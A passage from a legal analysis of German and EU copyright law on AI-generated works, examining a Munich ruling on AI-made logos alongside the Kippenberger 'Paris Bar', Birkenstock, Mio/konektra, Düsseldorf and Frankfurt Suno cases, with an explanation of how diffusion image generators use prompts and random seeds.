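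The claimant would probably have lost on that question too. A handshake between a darker and a lighter hand is a familiar symbol of diversity, so it is doubtful that his choice of colours gave the logo a unique appearance. The choice was free, but IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) explains in its summary of *Mio/konektra* that a court cannot presume a choice is creative merely because no technical or other constraint dictated it. Copyright in the colour pairing alone would also come close to giving one person control over the idea of representing diversity through two skin colours. The Munich judge did not cite *Mio/konektra* or make these arguments, but they justify the result better than the fact that the AI drew the hands before the claimant chose their colours.

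## Is prompting like using a tool or like commissioning a designer?

The prompting in this case was more like commissioning a designer than using a tool. The claimant described the logos he wanted and the AI drew them, much as a designer would for a client. But the comparison does not suit every use of an image generator. It also fails on ownership, because an AI, unlike a designer, cannot hold copyright.

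### The sculptor and the client

The claimant argued that AI is a tool like any other, though an unusually powerful one (paragraph 7). He said that using a tool does not prevent copyright as long as the design stems from a human creative act. He considered his working process strong evidence of such an act, because each round of revision brought the picture closer to his instructions. He compared himself to a sculptor who carves a statue in steps, checks after each one whether it matches the idea in his head, and corrects it if necessary.

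The defendant replied that the user only supplies ideas or places an order, while the AI automatically selects, combines and works out the elements of the picture (paragraphs 10 and 11). He said the user cannot control the process or foresee the output. He called the AI a "black box" because even its developers cannot explain in detail how it arrives at a particular picture. He also argued that the human share of the creative work had disappeared, since anyone can now make complex pictures in large numbers with minimal effort.

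The argument about effort is weak. If copyright does not depend on hard work, a work should not lose protection because it was easy to make. A photograph taken in a fraction of a second can be protected. The black-box argument is not much better if the objection is that users cannot explain how the model works. Few painters could explain the chemistry of their paints, but they still count as authors.

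Control and foreseeability are more serious objections, but AG München did not rule on them in general terms. Its comparison of the envelope prompt with a written order to a human developer (paragraph 26) is about what this claimant typed. Although the defendant won, the court did not adopt his broadest argument, that AI output is always too unpredictable for copyright. It accepted in paragraph 19 that a user's influence during prompting can lead to protection.

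### How a prompt becomes a picture

Nobody outside the case can say exactly how the claimant's unnamed tool worked, but many well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, are diffusion models, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Developers train such a model on pictures with captions. They add random noise to a picture, like the specks on an untuned television, and train the model to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The model can then help remove noise because it can predict it.

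To make a new picture, the system starts with nothing but noise:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The system generates a field of random noise. A number called the seed determines which noise it generates.
3. The model uses the encoded prompt to predict the noise in the field, and the system removes some of it.
4. The system repeats the third step until a clear picture remains.

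The prompt and the noise interact throughout image generation. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) explains that for each patch of the noisy picture, the model calculates which words of the prompt should influence that patch. So if the prompt includes a handshake and a bell, the starting noise helps determine where the bell appears.

The finished picture *x* is a sample from *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability distribution of pictures given the encoded prompt *c*. The prompt makes some pictures likely and others unlikely, and the random start determines which of the likely ones the user gets. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture. If the user keeps the seed and all other settings the same, the system will normally produce the same picture again, even though the user could not have foreseen it the first time.

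### How much of the picture the user controls

*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the starting noise strongly influences colours and the poses of objects, whatever the prompt. Pictures of a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often have similar layouts.

*VisualPrompter* (2025) seems to point the other way. It tested two image generators with five seeds on more than a thousand prompts, and the seed made almost no difference to the scores. But those scores measured whether the pictures contained what the prompts asked for. The paper accepts that chance can affect the layout and claims only that it hardly affects the content. Its averages can also hide individual failures. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises lead away from the prompt's meaning even when the user sets the system to follow the prompt closely.

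Someone who asks for an envelope in front of a building with columns will usually get both, but their size, angle and arrangement will depend largely on chance. This makes copyright harder to claim, because protectable expression would normally lie in the arrangement and the drawing. A typical prompt gives the user most control over the subject, which is an idea and so not protected by copyright.

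Users can reduce the role of chance. If a tool lets them reuse a seed, they can change the wording and keep a similar layout. They can also try many seeds and keep one that suits the prompt, and *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) describes a way to automate that search. *Golden RPG* (2026) adjusts the starting noise region by region, and *LGTM* (2026) adjusts it to steer the lighting. Researchers were still working on this in 2026, which suggests that words alone do not give reliable control over composition.

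Some of these experiments used older models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2022, and the newest commercial systems may follow prompts more closely. This would not have helped the claimant, who had made his logos by July 2025.

All this weakens the comparison with a sculptor. A sculptor can correct a statue's nose without changing the rest, but a user who changes one word of a prompt and runs it again with a new seed may get a completely different picture. The comparison works better for tools that change only part of an existing picture. The claimant may have used one, since he kept asking for changes to "the hands" and "the bell" as if they were still there. But a sculptor also makes each cut himself, while the claimant asked for a more artistic bell and waited to see the result.

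A court could also test where a picture's features came from by running the same prompt with several random seeds. Features that change between pictures came from chance. The rest came from either the prompt or the model's tendencies, and deleting the relevant instruction should show which. In the handshake logo, the darker hand in the suit sleeve would probably still appear with new seeds but disappear without the instruction, while the exact shape of the grip would vary with the seed.

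### Does chance rule out authorship?

Artists used chance long before AI, and copyright does not require them to foresee every detail. Wolters Kluwer gives the example of Gerhard Richter's window in the south transept of Cologne Cathedral, made of 11,263 glass squares. Richter chose 72 colours to match the cathedral's medieval windows and told a computer where the squares should go and how to mirror the patterns. The computer distributed the colours at random within those limits. Where the result looked like a number or a face, he changed it by hand.

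The same commentary cites a 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court Cologne on this window as a sign that German courts treat the computer as a mere tool if the artist can document control over the framework. That reads too much into the case, which was about a picture agency that had offered photographs of the cathedral's interior for commercial use. The agency had to pay about 35,000 euros for 220 photographs, according to the court's press release, *Bildagentur muss Schadensersatz für Fotos aus dem Innenraum des Kölner Doms zahlen* (Oberlandesgericht Köln, 2025). Part of the money went to Richter because some of the photographs showed his window. Nobody disputed that the window was a work, so the judges had no reason to examine the role of chance.

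The example is still persuasive without the ruling. Chance affected only which colour went where, and Richter changed the arrangement when he disliked it. Street photographers similarly cannot foresee who will walk into the picture, but they choose the viewpoint, the framing and the moment to press the button. Their choices remain visible whatever chance adds, so unpredictability alone does not rule out authorship.

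AI-generated pictures also differ from the window in where their non-random features come from. In Richter's design, everything that was not left to chance came from Richter or the building. In an AI-generated logo, much of what is not random comes from the model's training, including what a bell looks like and how designers usually simplify an envelope. The user did not choose these things either, so the amount of chance is a poor measure of authorship. It is more useful to ask which creative choices remain the user's after setting aside both chance and what the model learned from other pictures.

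### The "Paris Bar" paintings

If prompting can resemble a commission, the law on commissioned art should help show when the person giving the order is an author. On 18 December 2025, eight weeks before the logo ruling, the Higher Regional Court Munich decided such a case (29 U 3581/23 e). Its judgment, OLG München's *Tatsächliche Vermutung für (Mit-)Urheberschaft bei eigenhändiger Herstellung eines Kunstwerks* (2025), concerns two paintings of the Paris Bar, a restaurant in Berlin. The court removed the names from the published text, but news reports such as Artnet News' *A German Court Rules That Martin Kippenberger’s Estate Must Name a Painter* identify the artist as Martin Kippenberger and the painter as Götz Valien.

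Kippenberger was left out of a large Berlin exhibition in 1991, so he hung his own show in the Paris Bar. A photographer recorded it for him. Kippenberger chose one photograph and sent an enlargement to a firm that painted cinema posters, ordering it to transfer the scene to a canvas measuring 212 by 382 centimetres. He did not know or care which of the firm's painters would do the work (paragraph 3). Valien took the job for 1,000 marks. In 1993 Valien painted a second version from another photograph, which showed the bar with the first painting on its wall. He had no personal contact with Kippenberger on either occasion.

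Christie's sold the first painting as a Kippenberger in 2009 for £2,281,250. Valien learned only then who had ordered it, according to Raue, the law firm that represented him. Kippenberger's estate did not credit Valien in the official catalogue of the artist's works. Valien sued in 2022 to make the estate name him as co-author, and won at the Regional Court Munich I and on appeal. The appeal court did not grant leave for a further appeal (paragraph 146).

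### What it takes to rebut the presumption

German law distinguishes authors from assistants. People who only carry out somebody else's design, with no room for creative choices of their own, are assistants and get no copyright (paragraphs 82 and 83). Celik's *From commissioned painter to co-author based on “Paris Bar”* gives the example of Rubens, whose assistants often painted backgrounds to strict specifications. Rubens remained the sole author because they made no independent decisions about style. The appeal court called the boundary fluid and added that a person's contractual status does not determine which side they fall on.

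Anyone who claims to be an author must normally prove it by pointing to specific creative contributions. But a person who makes an artwork with their own hands usually benefits from a factual presumption that they are its author, and even its only author (paragraph 86). To rebut this, the other side must prove that somebody's instructions fixed the design so strictly, down to the details, that the maker only had to carry it out by hand, which the court considered a rare exception. Merely asserting that somebody gave the maker precise instructions is not enough.

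The estate had an unusually good argument for that exception, namely that an instruction could hardly be more detailed than a photograph to copy. According to the estate, Kippenberger had also ordered a photorealistic style, chosen a firm known for it and supplied the canvas. Valien had even worked with a projector. The court assumed that Kippenberger had given all these instructions and still found that they left room for creative choices (paragraphs 103 and 104). Photorealist paintings can differ greatly, for instance in how visible the brushstrokes are. The poster firm's earlier paintings for Kippenberger varied too, so he knew that its painters had no uniform style.

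Besides relying on the presumption, the court compared reproductions of the photographs and the paintings, and found many differences that enlarging a photograph could not explain. In the first painting, Valien used visible brushstrokes and a warm orange-red tone, and added blue to the shadows of the tablecloths and napkins. He also removed distracting reflections and made the pictures on the restaurant's wall look more three-dimensional (paragraphs 96 to 99).

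The court held that Kippenberger and Valien had created the paintings jointly, even though they never spoke, because both wanted to put the scene on canvas and Kippenberger accepted the results (paragraphs 118 to 121). Valien had only asked to be recognized as co-author, so the court did not need to examine how creative Kippenberger's contribution was.

The Kippenberger case supports the comparison in the logo ruling, although the Munich Local Court did not cite it. Kippenberger's photograph showed the painter every table and every picture on the wall, yet the painter still had enough freedom to become an author. A prompt of a few sentences determines far less of the image. If the claimant had sent his 1,700-character prompt to a human designer, the designer would presumably have been the author of the logo, and the claimant would have been a client who supplied ideas.

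The claimant followed the work more closely than Kippenberger, who gave Valien no feedback. But sending a designer's drafts back several times does not make a client an author, unless the corrections are themselves creative choices that appear in the result. Kippenberger's claim to authorship rests on the fact that he selected and hung the pictures in the bar and chose the photograph. The quoted prompts do not show that the claimant gave the AI anything comparable.

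### Where the comparison with a human painter ends

In the "Paris Bar" case, someone would have owned the copyright whatever the court decided. Kippenberger's instructions left some choices open, and Valien became a co-author by making them. When a user leaves the same choices to an AI, nobody acquires rights in them. An author has to be human, as Wolters Kluwer explains. The law measures the duration of copyright from the author's death and gives the author personal rights, neither of which makes sense for a machine.

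The same reasoning can leave a picture with no author. heise online's *AI images in copyright law* reports that the Higher Regional Court Düsseldorf also held in April 2026 that purely machine-generated output generally has no copyright. If a human designer had drawn the envelope logo from the claimant's prompt, and the result was original, the defendant would have needed the designer's permission to copy it. The claimant could have acquired the right to use the logo, and to stop others from using it, by contract. Because an AI drew it, the claimant had no designer to acquire rights from, and the defendant could copy the logo without infringing copyright.

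The presumption in favour of the maker does not apply here either. It makes sense because a person who paints a picture almost inevitably makes creative choices. An AI user cannot rely on the presumption because they did not make the picture by hand, and a court cannot presume that the machine is an author.

Jenkins objects to calling AI a tool because the word implies that the technology is neutral. She points to theorists of cultural production who prefer the term "distributed creative agency" between humans and non-human actors. That may describe the making of the handshake logo better than comparing the claimant to a sculptor or a client. But copyright can belong only to people, so a judge would still have to decide which part of the logo came from the claimant.

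The comparison with a commission is misleading if it treats the AI as a rival author. The Munich judge seems to have been aware of this, and put the AI's design "decision" in quotation marks in paragraph 22, but still required the user's creative elements to dominate. The "Paris Bar" court did not compare the size of Kippenberger's and Valien's contributions, because a co-author needs only to have made a creative contribution. Kippenberger could therefore share the copyright with Valien, the painter, who had determined much of what a viewer sees. Under the Munich test, someone who gave an AI equally detailed instructions might get no copyright, although no other person would have a competing claim.

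## Did the court demand more from an AI user than from other authors?

The court demanded more in one respect, because it required the claimant's creative choices to dominate the whole picture, which EU law does not require of other authors. But the judge was entitled to ask how the claimant had made his logos, since an AI-generated picture does not show which of its features a person chose.

### Jenkins's objection

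Jenkins published the main academic criticism a week after the ruling and saw in the judgment a hint of a "technology-specific evidential threshold". When other authors sue, they show the court the finished work, and the court infers free and creative choices from its form, but the claimant in Munich had to show those choices in the process, prompt by prompt. Jenkins finds this hard to reconcile with *Cofemel*, which applies the same standard of originality to every kind of work.

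She also points out that the judge never discussed whether the logos would be works if somebody had made them without AI. The reasoning deals only with how the prompts relate to the pictures. If a court would have protected the same handshake and bell drawn by hand, the claimant was denied copyright because he used AI, and the judge should have been able to explain why.

The objection mixes up the standard of originality, which a logo must meet before copyright protects it, with the evidence that persuades a judge that the logo meets it. EU law sets the same standard for all authors, but evidence that is enough for one author may not be enough for another.

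### What the older cases support

Jenkins relies first on paragraph 40 of *Levola Hengelo*, which requires a work to be identifiable. This supports her view that copyright is about the perceptible object. But that case was about whether anyone can identify the taste of a cheese objectively, so the CJEU did not need to explain how an author proves that the choices in an object were theirs.

*Painer*, the case about portrait photographs, helps her more. If a few decisions about pose and lighting can make a simple portrait a work, a court should not reject an AI user's decisions merely because they are few. With a photograph, though, there is rarely any doubt about how the decisions reached the picture, because the camera records the scene the photographer framed and lit. *Painer* therefore helps a user who can point to a creative choice in the picture, but it does not help them prove that they,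 and not the software, made that choice.

German law used to demand more creativity from applied art than from other art. The Federal Court of Justice gave up that rule in 2013 in *Geburtstagszug*, a case about a toy train. According to paragraph 13 of the court's *Birkenstocksandale* decision (2025), it did so because of the 2004 reform of German design law and the development of European copyright law. Jenkins notes that applied art now needs only the lowest level of creativity that German copyright protects, known as "kleine Münze" (small change). A logo therefore needs no more creativity than a painting to be protected.

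The Birkenstock case shows that a human designer's work can also fail this standard. The company claimed copyright in two sandals, the Madrid from 1963 and the Arizona from 1973, and sued a seller of similar ones. Both sides agreed that the sandals could have looked different, but the company lost because a designer must use that freedom creatively, not just have it (paragraph 24). The appeal court in Cologne had found that Karl Birkenstock kept to what was already known about health sandals and stayed within the skills of a shoemaker (paragraph 31), and the Federal Court of Justice saw no legal error in that finding.

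The court also did not readily infer copyright protection from the company's finished product. A claimant has to name the specific design elements that it says justify copyright (paragraph 30). Birkenstock described the tread of its sole only as an all-over pattern of lines, which the court considered uninformative. The distinctive bone pattern it wanted to rely on dated from 1981, years after both designs (paragraphs 35 and 36). Jenkins therefore slightly overstates how generously courts treat other authors.

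The company also submitted a sworn statement by Karl Birkenstock about the creative process. The appeal court considered it and found that it proved little (paragraph 33). So judges do look at such evidence when no AI is involved. But the company didn't depend on the statement, because the court could compare its sandals with others. The claimant in Munich had little to offer except his prompts.

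In the Birkenstock case, the court applied the idea of craft to the result, a sandal that any competent shoemaker might have designed, whereas the Munich judge applied it to the claimant's instructions, which the judge considered routine. Jenkins is right that the Munich ruling concentrates on the process, but whether the court was allowed to do so depends mostly on a judgment it did not cite.

### What the EU's highest court said about process and object

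In *Mio/konektra*, the CJEU (2025) had to decide whether a court should judge originality by the creative process or by the finished object. One of the two disputes was about dining tables made by the Swedish company Asplund. The other, which the German Federal Court of Justice had referred, was about the modular furniture system USM Haller.

The Swedish court that referred the first case described two approaches. A judge could start with the design process and ask which of the designer's choices went beyond what technical constraints dictated. The Swedish court feared that this would make originality more a question of evidence than of law, and that simple objects would qualify too easily (paragraphs 28 to 30). Or a judge could start with the table itself and ask whether it shows its designer's individuality (paragraph 32).

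The CJEU preferred the second approach. An original object must "reflect" its author's personality and "express" the author's choices, so both must be visible in it (paragraphs 70 and 71). A court must look for creative choices "in the shape of that subject matter" (paragraph 65, in IPPT's English wording).

But under paragraph 75 of the CJEU's judgment, a court may still consider the process, like the author's intentions, if the object itself expresses it, though the process can't be decisive. Under paragraph 77, the court must consider all relevant aspects of the case as they stood when the author designed the object. Rosati reads this broadly, and says in her summary that a court may consider anything that could prove the expression of free and creative choices.

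Paragraph 75 seems to count against the Munich ruling. The judge examined the prompts one by one and denied the handshake logo protection after considering as a whole how it was made (paragraph 27 of AG München's ruling), which looks very much like basing the assessment decisively on the process. Breuking (2026), in *The IP protection of AI output*, likewise reads *Mio/konektra* to mean that courts should assess creative choices from the object itself.

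In the furniture cases, however, the questions before the CJEU were about whether designs by people were creative enough, and nobody suggested that a machine had made the design decisions. In that setting, paragraph 75 prevents a designer from obtaining copyright in an ordinary table by telling an interesting story about how it was made. It does not address how a court should decide when a picture may well contain design decisions and the parties disagree about whether a person made them.

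Under the CJEU's test, the object must express free and creative choices that reflect the personality of *its author* (paragraph 61), so a court must also determine whose choices they were. This can matter for ordinary furniture too. To identify a designer's own creative elements in a table inspired by an older one (paragraph 79), a judge needs to see both tables. Prompts can similarly help a judge separate what the user contributed to an AI-generated logo from the rest of it.

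The CJEU is cautious about intentions because they are only ideas (paragraph 74). That reason applies less to the creative process, because a judge can check what instruction the author typed and what change followed. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on *Mio/konektra* similarly warns against always equating the creative process with the author's intention. Paragraph 75 still mentions both together, so this distinction can explain why process evidence is useful but cannot make it decisive.

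A court can follow all these paragraphs by using the prompts to identify which visible features the user determined, then looking at those features in the picture to decide whether they are creative. The Munich judge did the first part thoroughly but said little about the second, and on this point *Mio/konektra* supports Jenkins. For example, when rejecting the instruction about skin colours, the judge did not discuss what the contrast between the two hands contributes to the finished logo.

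It would not have helped the claimant much, though. Under paragraph 75, his rounds of revision could not be decisive, however many there were, and would count only as far as their result was visible in the logo.

### Why a picture made with AI needs different evidence

The form of a hand-drawn logo is evidence that choices were made and that a person made them. The defendant can still argue that the choices were banal or that the claimant copied them. An AI-generated logo may look exactly the same, but its form is not evidence of who decided on the lines. The two men in Munich disagreed about who had decided, and a court cannot settle a disputed fact by presuming it.

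Breuking used the image generator Midjourney to make a plate decorated with Lady Justice. His whole prompt was "a picture of a plate with legal images on it". A ceramic artist could have spent weeks on a plate that looked the same, and someone who saw only the two plates could not tell that Breuking had written ten words and left the design to the software. Breuking concludes that AI output without human creative input gets no copyright, but he can apply that conclusion to his plate only because he knows how it was made.

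If courts inferred human choices from the form of such a picture, AI users would face an easier test than other authors. Unlike the artist, who would get credit only for what she had done, Breuking would get credit for a composition he never thought about. Equal treatment therefore requires some evidence of how the picture was made.

Wolters Kluwer's commentary goes further. It argues that the law should place a higher evidentiary burden on people who used AI, because their instructions can lead to output that merely looks original, and calls the CJEU's silence on this in *Mio/konektra* regrettable. "Higher" is a doubtful description, since an AI user has to prove the same thing as Birkenstock, that a person's creative choices are visible in the object. The user needs different evidence because the object alone cannot prove who made those choices. A judge should also accept proof other than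 prompts, such as a dated sketch that the picture follows. Accepting only prompts would impose an extra requirement on AI users, but the Munich judge did not lay down such a rule.

Courts also ask about the process when no AI is involved. In the "Paris Bar" case, the Higher Regional Court Munich examined Kippenberger's instructions because it could not tell from the finished paintings alone who was responsible for their design. Courts need such evidence whenever somebody seriously disputes where the creative choices came from, and AI makes such disputes more common.

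The law on useful objects is another parallel. The Bundesgerichtshof approved of judges looking more closely at a sandal than at a pure work of art, to see whether its design goes beyond what its function dictates (paragraph 26). But as Wolters Kluwer's *German Federal Supreme Court rejects copyright protection for Birkenstock sandals* explains, functional requirements can limit a designer's choices but do not in principle call for more originality. A sandal may have its shape because feet need support, and a bell in an AI-generated logo may have its shape because the model learned it from other pictures of bells. In both cases the judge has to check whether the shape is due to something other than the author.

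So the objection to process evidence fails, at least in a case like this one, where the defendant disputed the claimant's authorship and the prompts were available.

Jenkins mentions section 72 of the German Copyright Act, which gives photographers a related right even in photographs that are not original. A careless holiday snapshot therefore gets a related right that a picture generated entirely by software does not. This difference may seem unfair to AI users, but the judge could not have avoided it, because it comes from a special rule that parliament made for photographs and not from the originality test.

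### Would the same logos be works if somebody had drawn them?

The logos might not have had copyright even if the claimant had made them without AI, so Potter Clarkson is too confident in having "no doubt" that they could have. All three use familiar symbols, such as an envelope or a section sign. The Birkenstock sandals did not qualify for copyright although their designer was free to make them differently.

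On the other hand, function restricts a logo much less than it restricts a sandal. Under paragraph 78 of *Mio/konektra*, an object made entirely of known shapes can also be original if its author arranged them creatively. The case for originality is probably strongest for the handshake logo, if the hands and the bell form an unusual combined shape. It is weaker for the envelope in front of a building, unless the drawing itself is distinctive.

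The judge did not have to decide this. The claim could succeed only if the logos were creative and the creativity came from the claimant, so it failed once the judge found that the claimant had not made the creative choices. Courts often decide a case on one ground and leave the others open. Leaving out the comparison that Jenkins wanted was not a legal error.

The comparison would still have improved the reasoning, because it shows which creative choices matter. Suppose the judge had found that the hand-drawn version would be a work because of the way the hands merge with the bell. The judge would then have had to ask who decided how to merge them. The quoted prompts show that the claimant left this to the AI, so he would have lost for a reason that anyone could check against the picture.

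Even if the court had found that the logo would be protected if drawn by hand, that would not have won him the case, because the AI may have contributed what made the logo worth protecting. The criticism of the judge's method is therefore fair, but it gives no reason to think the result was wrong.

### Must human choices dominate the whole picture?

The "dominate" threshold is harder to defend than the use of process evidence because it changes the standard. A user can still fail if the AI contributed more, even after proving beyond doubt that they made a creative choice and that it is visible in the picture.

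Nothing in *Mio/konektra* supports this. The CJEU repeated that expressing the author's free and creative choices is sufficient as well as necessary (paragraphs 49 and 70), and did not say how much of the object those choices must account for. Several other paragraphs assume that they may account for only a small part:

- The parts of a useful object follow the same rules as the whole. Copyright covers a part if it contains elements that express its author's own creation and contribute to the originality of the whole work (paragraph 66).
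- If a work draws on an earlier one by somebody else, only the new creative elements are original, and only copying those elements infringes the new copyright (paragraph 90).
- Using a comparatively small part of a work without permission can be an infringement if that part expresses the author's own intellectual creation (paragraph 85).

These rules work well for a picture of mixed origin. If a designer adds one original bird to a vase pattern that has been in the public domain for a century, the designer can have copyright in the bird even if the old pattern still dominates the vase. A person who adds an equally original bird to an AI-generated pattern should be in the same position, since in both cases the rest of the design is not theirs.

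*Painer* supports the same conclusion. Much of what a viewer sees in a portrait is the sitter's face, which the photographer did not create. If a court weighed the photographer's choices against everything else in the picture, many simple portraits could lose copyright protection.

The CJEU has since applied its test to a critical edition of a manuscript by Dimitrie Cantemir. A scholar had made corrections and additions to restore the text as closely as possible to what Cantemir had intended. Most of the material was presumably Cantemir's, and it is difficult to see how the corrections could have dominated it. According to Cohen Jehoram, in *ECJ decision in the Călinescu case*, the CJEU thought that the scholar seemed to have made the necessary free and creative choices. Cohen Jehoram concludes that no court in the EU may apply a threshold higher than the two usual requirements.

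Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text* cites paragraph 64 of the *Călinescu* judgment to show that a work can also be identifiable as a whole even though parts of it come from a text that is free to use. It warns national courts not to let an editor use this point to regain control over the free parts. The same caution is needed with AI, where copyright in a bird that a person designed must not extend to the whole pattern around it.

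One argument for the Munich threshold is that, under *Mio/konektra*, a creative choice must give the object "a unique appearance", in the wording of the CJEU's English press release. This could mean that the author's choices have to mark the object as a whole. The German text of paragraph 82 has "einen einzigartigen Aspekt", which sounds more like a single unique feature, although it may just be a literal translation of a French phrase about appearance. But neither version compares the author's contribution with anyone else's, and a small detail can make a whole logo distinctive.

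Legal certainty is another argument for requiring human choices to dominate, but the threshold does not provide it. Competitors cannot tell from an AI-generated picture that one bird came from a person and the leaves from a machine, and they also cannot tell whether the human choices dominate.

The judge might also have meant the threshold to apply only to a claim to the logo as a whole. This reading is harder to accept because the claimant's application covered the logos "or parts of them" (paragraph 8). The ruling does not deal with the smaller claim. The judge could have rejected it on the ground that the claimant had not identified a particular part as his own creation, as the Birkenstock ruling requires, since nothing in the judgment suggests that he had.

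The difference matters most when somebody copies a whole picture, as the defendant did, because the copy includes the element that the user created. Under the CJEU's approach, the user can stop that copying even if the AI drew nearly everything else, but a competitor can use the rest of the picture without that element. Under the Munich threshold, the competitor can use the whole picture.

This meant that the claimant would have needed only one creative element of his own in each logo. The only serious candidate was his choice of skin colours for the handshake, which was probably not creative enough. An appeal court could therefore have dropped the word "dominate" and still dismissed the claim.

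## How have higher German courts ruled since, and who must prove human authorship?

Two higher regional courts have ruled on AI and authorship since the Munich judgment. In April 2026 the Higher Regional Court Düsseldorf agreed that an AI-generated picture can be a work only if it expresses its user's creative choices. In October the Higher Regional Court Frankfurt protected song lyrics because their author had written a draft before anyone used AI on them. In both courts, the person claiming human authorship had to show it. The AI user in Düsseldorf explained nothing and failed to do so, while the songwriter in Frankfurt could describe how she had worked.

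### The diving dog

The Düsseldorf case (I-20 W 2/26) began with a photograph of a dog reaching for a red toy under water. According to Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, the photographer sells underwater portraits of dogs and had once cooperated with the operator of a dog school. The operator uploaded one of her pictures to an AI system, prompted it to generate a new image and published the result on his website. This technique, called image-to-image generation, starts from a picture as well as a text prompt. The new image also showed a diving dog, but heise online describes its style as almost comical. When her warning letter to him had no effect, the photographer applied for a preliminary injunction.

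The Regional Court Düsseldorf rejected her request because it considered the AI image a free adaptation. Under section 23(1) of the German Copyright Act, nobody may publish an adaptation of a work without its author's consent, but a newly created work that keeps a sufficient distance from the older one does not count as an adaptation.

The higher regional court confirmed the result on 2 April 2026 but rejected that reasoning. The exemption covers only new works, and the operator had not shown that his image was a new work.

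He won anyway, because the court found he had not copied anything protected. German courts used to compare the overall impression of two pictures. Following *Mio/konektra*, the Düsseldorf judges instead asked whether the photograph's creative elements were recognisable in the AI image. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* lists perspective, framing, sharpness and lighting as examples of such elements. The AI image did not reproduce them, and it lacked the dynamic quality the photographer had achieved through her choice of exposure and aperture. The two pictures shared only the motif of a dog reaching for a red toy under water, which anyone may use.

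The photographer would therefore have lost whether or not the AI image was a work, so the court's remarks on AI authorship carry less weight than if the outcome had depended on them. They still carry more authority than the Munich ruling because a higher regional court made them. IT lawyer Jens Ferner, whom heise online quotes, calls the decision the most precise guidance from a higher court so far, but he means its treatment of photographs that people feed into an AI, not the protection of AI output.

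### Which contributions count in Düsseldorf?

The two courts have nearly the same starting point on the protection of AI output. According to D Young & Co, the Düsseldorf judges require free and creative decisions in the prompting that give the output a personal touch. One way to do this is through sufficiently individual settings when programming the creation process for the specific work. The Munich judge had taken almost the same example from Dreyer's commentary, so the Düsseldorf judges probably either used the commentary too or had read the Munich ruling. If so, the two courts did not reach their similar positions entirely independently.

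heise online lists three kinds of contribution that can be enough in Düsseldorf:

- extremely detailed presettings
- continuous and highly specific corrections during prompting
- a conscious, creative selection from many intermediate results

The second matches the headnotes of AG München's ruling, under which influence may build up gradually during prompting. A request for a more artistic bell would not have helped the claimant in Düsseldorf either, because it is not "highly specific".

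The third seems to conflict with the Munich ruling, in which selection alone was not enough. But D Young & Co reports that the Düsseldorf court also considers it insufficient merely to select one of several AI "suggestions". The Decoder's short news item, *German court rules AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate the original*, makes the same point.

These accounts are compatible if the court distinguished between picking a finished picture and steering the process through repeated selection. Suppose a user generates thirty pictures of a dog, keeps one for its pose, and has the AI vary only that one. She then keeps the version with light from below and continues like this for ten rounds. Each choice determines what the next pictures can look like, even though she draws nothing herself. A person who picks one of four finished logos has no such influence.

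Even so, the AI proposed every pose and lighting setup in this example, and the user only kept or discarded them. A court would probably ask whether her choices followed an idea of her own that a viewer can see in the picture. The Düsseldorf judges did not need to address this because the operator had not described any selection. Relying on selection alone would be unwise until a court protects a picture on this ground.

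None of these accounts mentions the Munich requirement that the user's creative elements dominate the output. heise online refers to a "significant" human influence, and Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright* (2026) refers to sufficient free and creative decisions that reflect the user's personality. Düsseldorf may be less strict than Munich, since a lawyer summarising the decision would probably have mentioned this requirement. But the summaries are short, and the court did not have to weigh the user's contribution against the AI's because the user explained nothing.

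### A defendant can carry the burden too

The AI user in the Düsseldorf case was the defendant, whereas the one in Munich was the claimant. The Düsseldorf user still had to prove that his image was a work, because his defence depended on it. German civil courts generally expect each party to prove the facts that favour it, so the burden depends on who relies on the copyright or the exemption, not on who started the lawsuit.

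The court had told the operator that he needed to explain his prompts and creative decisions, but according to heise online, he could not or would not do so. He therefore lost the free-adaptation defence, though he still won the case. His silence may even have been sensible, since a full account could have shown which features of the photograph he had asked the AI to keep.

### The song and its two later versions

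In the Frankfurt case, the parties disputed whether AI had written the protected text at all. Pfitzer (2026), in *Songtext geschützt trotz KI*, describes how the lyrics came about, largely as the songwriter told it. In April 2025 she wrote a text about her own life, and on 25 April she recorded a first version, which the appeal court later called the raw version ("Rohversion"). She revised it the same day and gave it to her partner, a producer, who made the music with Suno, a program that generates complete songs from text. They released the song in July 2025.

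About three months later, another artist released two versions of a song that contained substantial parts of the lyrics. The songwriter applied for a preliminary injunction, and the Frankfurt Regional Court upheld the injunction on 17 December 2025. The other side argued that an AI had written the lyrics and that nobody owned copyright in them.

The accounts name different opponents. Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics*, a law firm's case overview, identifies the defendant in case 2-06 O 401/25 as the company that distributed the two versions. Pfitzer names the artist as the party who appealed in case 11 U 2/26. There may have been parallel proceedings, so the October ruling is not necessarily the appeal in that case. The lyrics and main arguments were the same in both.

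The regional court believed that the songwriter had written the lyrics herself, but it also considered the possibility that Suno had changed them. According to Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics (Regional Court Frankfurt)*, an AI-altered version is still covered by the copyright in the original text as long as the protected parts remain sufficiently recognisable. She could therefore stop distribution of the entire song, although she had rights only in the words. The court added, without having to decide the point, that there would be a strong case for denying protection if she had created the lyrics with AI.

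### Why Suno's changes did not matter

The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court largely confirmed the injunction on 1 October 2026. The artist may not put the two songs online, copy them or advertise them, and she must disclose her income from them, the number of streams and the other companies involved.

The songwriter said that Suno had only fitted her words to the music, by smoothing the pronunciation and adjusting stresses and entries. The court did not check how much the program had changed the text. It looked at the raw version instead and found it to be a work, because its terse, explicit and striking language underlines the main character's development in an independent way.

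The case involved three texts: the songwriter's draft, the version released with Suno's help, and the artist's lyrics. If protected elements of the draft reappear in the artist's lyrics, the artist has infringed the copyright in the draft, whatever Suno did in between. According to Pfitzer, the court considered even a comparatively small part of a work enough if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The songwriter would have had a problem only if the artist had taken nothing but passages Suno had added.

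The argument that the songwriter had transferred her rights to Suno by accepting its terms of use also failed, because whatever those terms covered, she had not used Suno for the raw version.

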